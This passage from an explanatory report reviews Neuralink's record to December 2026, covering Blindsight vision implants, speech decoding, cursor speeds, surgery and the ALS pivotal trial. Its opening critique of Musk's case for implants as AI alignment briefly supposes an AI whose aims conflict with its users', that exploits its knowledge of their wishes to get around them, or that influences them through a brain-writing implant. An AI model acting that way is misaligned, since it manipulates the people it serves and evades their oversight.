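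The more interesting reply is that an implant could read things the person never sets out to send. Suppose an AI proposes a plan and the implant picks up the user's doubt or alarm before they have found words for it. Reading such reactions might get past the limit on deliberate output, and it comes closest to Musk's idea of sending whole concepts "uncompressed". Nobody has shown that it would work. It would also give users less control over the exchange, even though more information would pass through it, because the AI would continuously read reactions they hadn't decided to share, whereas someone typing an instruction chooses what to say.

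Steering an AI also probably doesn't take many bits. "Stop" takes one, provided the AI obeys, and ten bits are enough to choose among 1,024 plans. Someone supervising a fast AI is more likely to run out of time to understand what it has done, and being able to send commands faster doesn't help with that. Writing information to the brain might help in principle, but Zheng and Meister's limit seems to apply to taking in ideas as well as expressing them. A device that can write to any brain region would also give a badly behaved AI a new way to influence its user.

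The objection that seems hardest to answer is that an AI could know what people want without wanting to help them get it. A good chess player knows what the opponent wants and uses that knowledge to win. If an AI's aims conflict with ours, understanding our wishes perfectly wouldn't change those aims, and could make the AI better at getting around us.

Musk could answer that misunderstanding is still part of the problem. Developers train AI systems partly on human judgements, and richer information about what people value could improve that training. This is a fair point, but it supports only the much weaker claim that implants might supply useful training data, as might better surveys or longer conversations.

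Musk could also say that the objection applies only to two separate parties, whereas he wants the person and the AI to become one, which Vance calls "the Merge". He thinks of AI as a further layer of the mind, on top of the cortex and the older limbic system, which handles emotion and drives. The cortex is the more intelligent of those two but still spends much of its effort serving the limbic system's drives, so a much more intelligent AI layer might serve both. The analogy is weak on the most important point, because the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body and die together, while an AI would be trained elsewhere by a company and could keep running without its user.

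Even if the argument worked, conveying a *collective* will would require a great many implants. Neuralink told investors it was aiming for 20,000 operations a year by 2031. At that rate, reaching a million people would take 50 years.

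## Which milestones had been met by December 2026?

By early December 2026, Neuralink had met the main 2025 milestone on its roadmap, an implant for speech. It had not announced either of the 2026 milestones, a first Blindsight participant and a 3,000-channel device. The Blindsight delay matters more because that implant would be the company's first real test of writing signals to the human brain.

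### How Blindsight would produce vision

Blindsight converts a camera's pictures into electrical pulses and sends them wirelessly to an implant, which stimulates the visual cortex at the back of the brain, as zhangguanghua (2026) explained in *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*. The person should then see phosphenes, spots of light with no source in front of the eyes. They are often round, white and featureless, according to *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation for the differentiable optimization of visual cortical prostheses*.

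The signal skips the eye and the optic nerve, so the implant could help people with damage to either. Musk says it will also work for people who have never seen. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a 2026 review, more cautiously suggests such implants for most forms of acquired blindness. In someone blind from birth, the visual cortex has developed without input from the eyes, so stimulating it may not feel like seeing.

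Engineers can predict roughly where a phosphene will appear, because the first stage of the visual cortex is laid out as a map of the visual field. Fine and Boynton (2024), in *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects*, of stimulating the visual cortex, used a standard formula for the map:

w = log(z + 0.5)

Here z is a position in the visual field, in degrees from the centre of gaze, and w is the matching position on the flattened cortex. A small step across the cortex moves the phosphene by an amount proportional to z + 0.5, which is 21 times as large 10 degrees from the centre as at the centre. Two electrodes that produce phosphenes a tenth of a degree apart at the centre would, with the same spacing, produce phosphenes about two degrees apart at 10 degrees. An implant could therefore give much finer detail at the centre of gaze, if surgeons can reach the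 matching tissue.

Neuralink has designed a new stimulation chip for Blindsight, called S2, with 1,680 channels, according to Neurotech Reports' *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (2025). If every channel produced one distinct dot, the user would see a grid of about 41 by 41. Musk has compared the first version to early Nintendo graphics, but the original Nintendo console drew 256 by 240 pixels, about 37 times the number of dots in that grid.

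The main evidence so far comes from a monkey. On 13 June 2025, Neuralink engineer Joseph O'Doherty told a conference that, at least two-thirds of the time, the monkey had moved its eyes toward something the researchers were trying to make it see (Bloomberg Law, *Neuralink Device Helps Monkey See Something That's Not There*, 2025). How impressive this is depends on how many places the target could appear in, because a monkey that was only guessing would be right half the time with two places and a tenth of the time with ten.

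The result is good evidence that the animal perceived something and knew roughly where it was. But an eye movement can't show whether it saw a crisp dot or a smear, and perceiving one spot doesn't show that it could perceive a shape. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of such experiments, describes how monkeys had already been reporting stimulation of the cortex by eye movements or lever presses for years. An academic team had also put 1,024 electrodes in the visual cortex of monkeys and stimulated them in sequence to suggest movement, and the animals identified the direction 70 to 80 percent of the time.

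The visual cortex lies deeper in the human brain than in a monkey's, so Neuralink plans to use its surgical robot to reach deeper, according to The Debrief's *Neuralink Tests Show Monkey Can “See” Without Using Its Eyes*. Musk has said that one monkey kept a visual implant for about three years. That would be encouraging for durability, but the company has not published data on how well the implant still worked.

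### When will a person receive it?

In June 2025, The Debrief reported that Musk hoped to begin human tests by the end of that year. He also told an audience at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that the first vision implants would come in "the next six to 12 months". That period ended in June 2026, as AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight* noted. O'Doherty's talk and the roadmap both gave 2026 as the date.

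On 1 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness* quoted Musk as saying the device was "ready from an engineering standpoint" and "just waiting on regulatory approval". On 3 December he reposted a company video that included Blindsight images, and said the first implant was coming soon. The next day, Delgado (2026) repeated the forecast in *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk*. Neuralink had still not announced an implant or FDA clearance for a trial.

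zhangguanghua found no Neuralink vision study on the US trial registry, but expected the first operation before the end of 2026. The registry is weak evidence, because small feasibility studies of devices don't have to register. The forecast still looks optimistic. After the FDA cleared the company's first human trial in May 2023, Neuralink took eight months to operate on Arbaugh. It would presumably be quicker now that it has trained surgeons and several hospital sites, but it would need to be very much quicker.

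In September 2026, two websites imitating real news outlets claimed that Neuralink had implanted Blindsight in a blind cat called Kaya. AI Shift News traced the story and found that it was fake.

### Could it be better than normal sight?

Musk wrote that Blindsight "ultimately may exceed normal human vision". Fine and Boynton (2024), in *Brain implants to restore sight face a fundamental problem*, replied that he was treating neurons like pixels on a screen. Their simulation shows why this is a mistake. It first estimates how far current spreads from an electrode and how strongly it drives nearby cells. Each cell has a receptive field, the patch of the visual field it responds to. The model predicts the phosphene by adding up the receptive fields of all the stimulated cells, weighted by how strongly the current drives each one.

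The predictions matched earlier results from people fairly well. The correlation was about 0.8 for the effect of pulse length on the current needed to produce a visible phosphene, and slightly lower for brightness. The pair then simulated an implant with 45,000 electrodes, almost 27 times the number of channels in S2. The University of Washington (2024) reported that a film of a cat that is clear at 45,000 pixels came out blurry and barely recognisable.

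In normal sight, a small spot of light affects thousands of cells with overlapping receptive fields, and the sharpness of the image depends on the pattern across all of them. An electrode stimulates neighbouring cells that no real object would activate together, so engineers would have to learn what each cell contributes. Fine said that mapping 44,000 cells in a blind person, by stimulating each one and asking for a drawing, would take years. At five minutes a cell, that would take about 3,700 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work.

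The simulation has limits. Most of the human studies behind it used electrodes on the surface of the brain, whereas Neuralink's go inside, and the model leaves out anything a user might learn with practice. Fine accepts that a conceptual breakthrough could supply the missing code, or that people might learn to use a wrong one, but she sees no evidence that they can adapt on that scale. Since Musk's "ultimately" has no date, the simulation can't refute him. It does make it unlikely that adding electrodes will be enough. (An implant could beat the eye in one narrow way, by using a camera that picks up infrared light, and still give very blurry vision.)

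Results from other implants are closer to the simulation than to Musk's forecast. On 29 October 2026, Rush University Medical Center in Chicago announced the third operation with the ICVP, a wireless visual implant developed at the Illinois Institute of Technology. The surgeons placed 34 small stimulators with 544 electrodes in all (Laws, 2026, *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*). The team compares the vision it gives to looking through the holes of a colander. The implant doesn't let users read, recognise faces or give up a cane, and is meant to help with tasks that need only a little visual guidance.

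*Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first two ICVP participants have 400 and 512 electrodes. Orion has only 60, on the surface of the brain, but six people have received it, with follow-up of up to six years. Its users could locate fist-sized targets and detect a moving bar. S2 would have about three times as many channels as the largest ICVP, and the extra channels might well make such tasks easier.

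Continued use may be a better test of an implant than resolution. Surgeons implanted the Argus II, a 60-electrode retinal device, in about 400 people before its maker dropped it in 2019. In one long-term study that Zhou and colleagues describe, all ten patients had stopped using theirs, mainly because the vision was poor and tiring to interpret. *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Science Corp, a rival of Neuralink, received clearance in July 2026 to sell a newer retinal implant in Europe. That implant needs surviving cells in the retina, so it can't replace a cortical implant for people who have lost those cells or the optic nerve.

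### Participants

Seo's goal was 20 participants by the end of 2025. Neuralink had seven in June and 12 in September, and on 28 January 2026 it announced 21, according to Reuters. It therefore met the goal or missed it by a few weeks at most. The January figure is for people "enrolled" in trials, which might include some still waiting for surgery. The latest count, from 25 November 2026, is "30+".

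The pace fell from about two new participants a month to about one, unless "30+" means a much larger number. The limited number of places in each feasibility study may explain the slowdown, so it doesn't necessarily show that Neuralink couldn't operate faster. The Drey Dossier noted that the company's trial in the United Arab Emirates had passed its estimated completion date for primary results without a public count of how many people had enrolled.

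### Speech

Neuralink's speech study, VOICE, began around October 2025, according to registration details republished by Xogene. That date fits the roadmap, although a study can open some time before its first operation. Neuralink plans to enrol about six people at one site in Dallas, according to FindATrial's *Robotic implantation of a precise brain‑computer interface to restore communication*. In September 2026, Neuralink released a video of the third participant, Terry, who has ALS (Quintet, 2026, *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words*).

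The first figures came in October. One participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and a word error rate of 5.8 percent. Seventy-five words a minute is about half the speed of ordinary conversation and about four times the speed of typing with a cursor at 8 bits per second.

Several academic groups reached this milestone earlier. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026), a commentary whose title calls Musk "not yet number one", compares the VOICE result with theirs. In 2023, a Stanford team reported 62 words a minute with a 23.8 percent word error rate, using a vocabulary the same size as VOICE's, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco reported 78 words a minute. Neuralink's result, three years later, is much more accurate than Stanford's and about as fast as San Francisco's.

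The strongest comparison is with Casey Harrell, a participant at the University of California, Davis, who also has ALS. He used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, or about six and a half hours a day, and produced over 180,000 sentences. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he worked full time with it and didn't need researchers present. According to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*, Harrell could rate and correct each statement, so his accuracy isn't directly comparable with an error rate from a set test. Still, 19 months of use at home is far better evidence that a device is useful than one good week.

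Decoding software is also improving outside Neuralink. *FETTUCCINE* (Pandarinath, 2026) reports a decoder that can run on a mobile device and had an error rate as low as 4.39 percent on public recordings from one speech-implant user. Decoding stored data is easier than decoding a live conversation. Neuralink's most distinctive contribution is its wireless hardware, but Paradromics has also begun a trial of a wireless speech implant, according to Neuroscience News' *Clinical Trial Tests Fully Implantable BCI for Advanced ALS*.

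### Channels and speed

Nobody is publicly known to have a 3,000-channel Neuralink implant. According to McGill, the devices implanted in people have 1,024 electrodes, the same number as the one Arbaugh received in January 2024. This isn't a strong source, but Neuralink would have an obvious reason to announce an implant with more channels, and it hasn't.

Cursor speed has risen without more channels. In October 2026, Neuralink reported a record of 11.32 bits per second. Musk spoke of a rate of roughly 10 in July 2024, and Arbaugh's best eventually reached 9.51, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. The new record is 19 percent higher than Arbaugh's best. Musk's nearer-term target from August 2024 was 100 bits per second or more.

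VOICE makes little progress toward the target, because 75 words a minute is only about six bits per second, at roughly one bit per letter of English. Speech is far better for conversation than clicking on letters, but so far neither has let a user go much faster than the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister consider typical of human behaviour.

The method behind the cursor record may matter more than the score. Łysoń (2026) reported in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* that Neuralink had collected over 50,000 hours of brain recordings from participants, or about 5.7 years' worth. Most of the recordings had no labels showing what the person was trying to do. The company first trained a neural network to find regularities in these recordings, then built its decoders on top of that network. Neuralink reports that the decoders kept working for weeks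 without recalibration, which is probably more useful to someone who uses the implant every day than an extra bit or two per second.

### Surgery and the pivotal trial

On 30 June 2026, Neuralink announced that it had inserted threads straight through the dura for the first time in its clinical trials, without a surgeon first cutting this membrane open. Leaving the dura intact removes a delicate manual step and should help keep air out of the skull, which Neuralink blamed in part for the retraction of Arbaugh's threads. But the dura can hide blood vessels that the robot has to avoid, and one operation is not enough to show whether the benefits outweigh that risk.

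On 31 December 2025, Musk promised that in 2026 Neuralink would begin "high-volume production" and move to almost entirely automated surgery. The new procedure is a step toward automated surgery. High-volume production still looked some way off on 2 December 2026, when Seo was advertising for a head of manufacturing. He said more than 10,000 people were on the waiting list.

The clearest regulatory advance is LINK, the pivotal trial that the FDA cleared in November 2026. It is for people with ALS (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*), and it was recruiting by early December. Silverman noted that the announcement omitted the number of participants and the length of the trial. Without those details, it is hard to judge whether Neuralink can win approval by 2029, as it told investors it expected to.

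The Drey Dossier raised a different concern. In February 2025, DOGE, the government cost-cutting drive associated with Musk, dismissed about 20 people from the FDA office that reviews Neuralink, including scientists evaluating its implants. This is a serious conflict of interest and a good reason to want the trial's full results, but it isn't evidence that the FDA cleared LINK improperly.

### How outsiders judge the record

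Outside commentators rate Neuralink's engineering more highly than its forecasts. Fine said Musk was making important strides in the engineering of visual implants, but called his promise of better-than-human vision "a dangerous thing to say", because people who go blind late in life can be desperate to see again. 江流川 considered integration the company's main advantage, since it develops the electrodes, robot, wireless link and decoding software together, but warned that fading signals, frequent calibration and errors that change the meaning of a sentence are still obstacles to everyday use. AI Shift News said Blindsight was behind its public timeline, but considered such a delay normal for a medical device.

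Much of the record is still hard for outsiders to check. The research listed on Neuralink's website includes journal papers on its early electrode system and its chip, a workshop summary about trial design, and a preprint on the motor cortex. The closest thing to a journal paper on results in people is a conference abstract on VOICE, published in *Muscle & Nerve* in October 2026. An abstract gives far less detail than a full paper, and it is still unclear, for example, whether 75 words a minute was an average or a peak, and whether the participant was reading set sentences or talking freely.

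Hospitals have confirmed some of Neuralink's claims. University College London Hospitals, one of two British trial sites, described a patient who controlled a computer within hours of surgery in the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*. Accounts like this make it very unlikely that the demonstrations are staged, although the hospitals are partners in the trials. But the evidence for the cursor record, the weeks without recalibration and the operation through the dura comes mainly from Neuralink's own posts and videos, and the evidence for the Blindsight result comes from a conference talk by one of its engineers.
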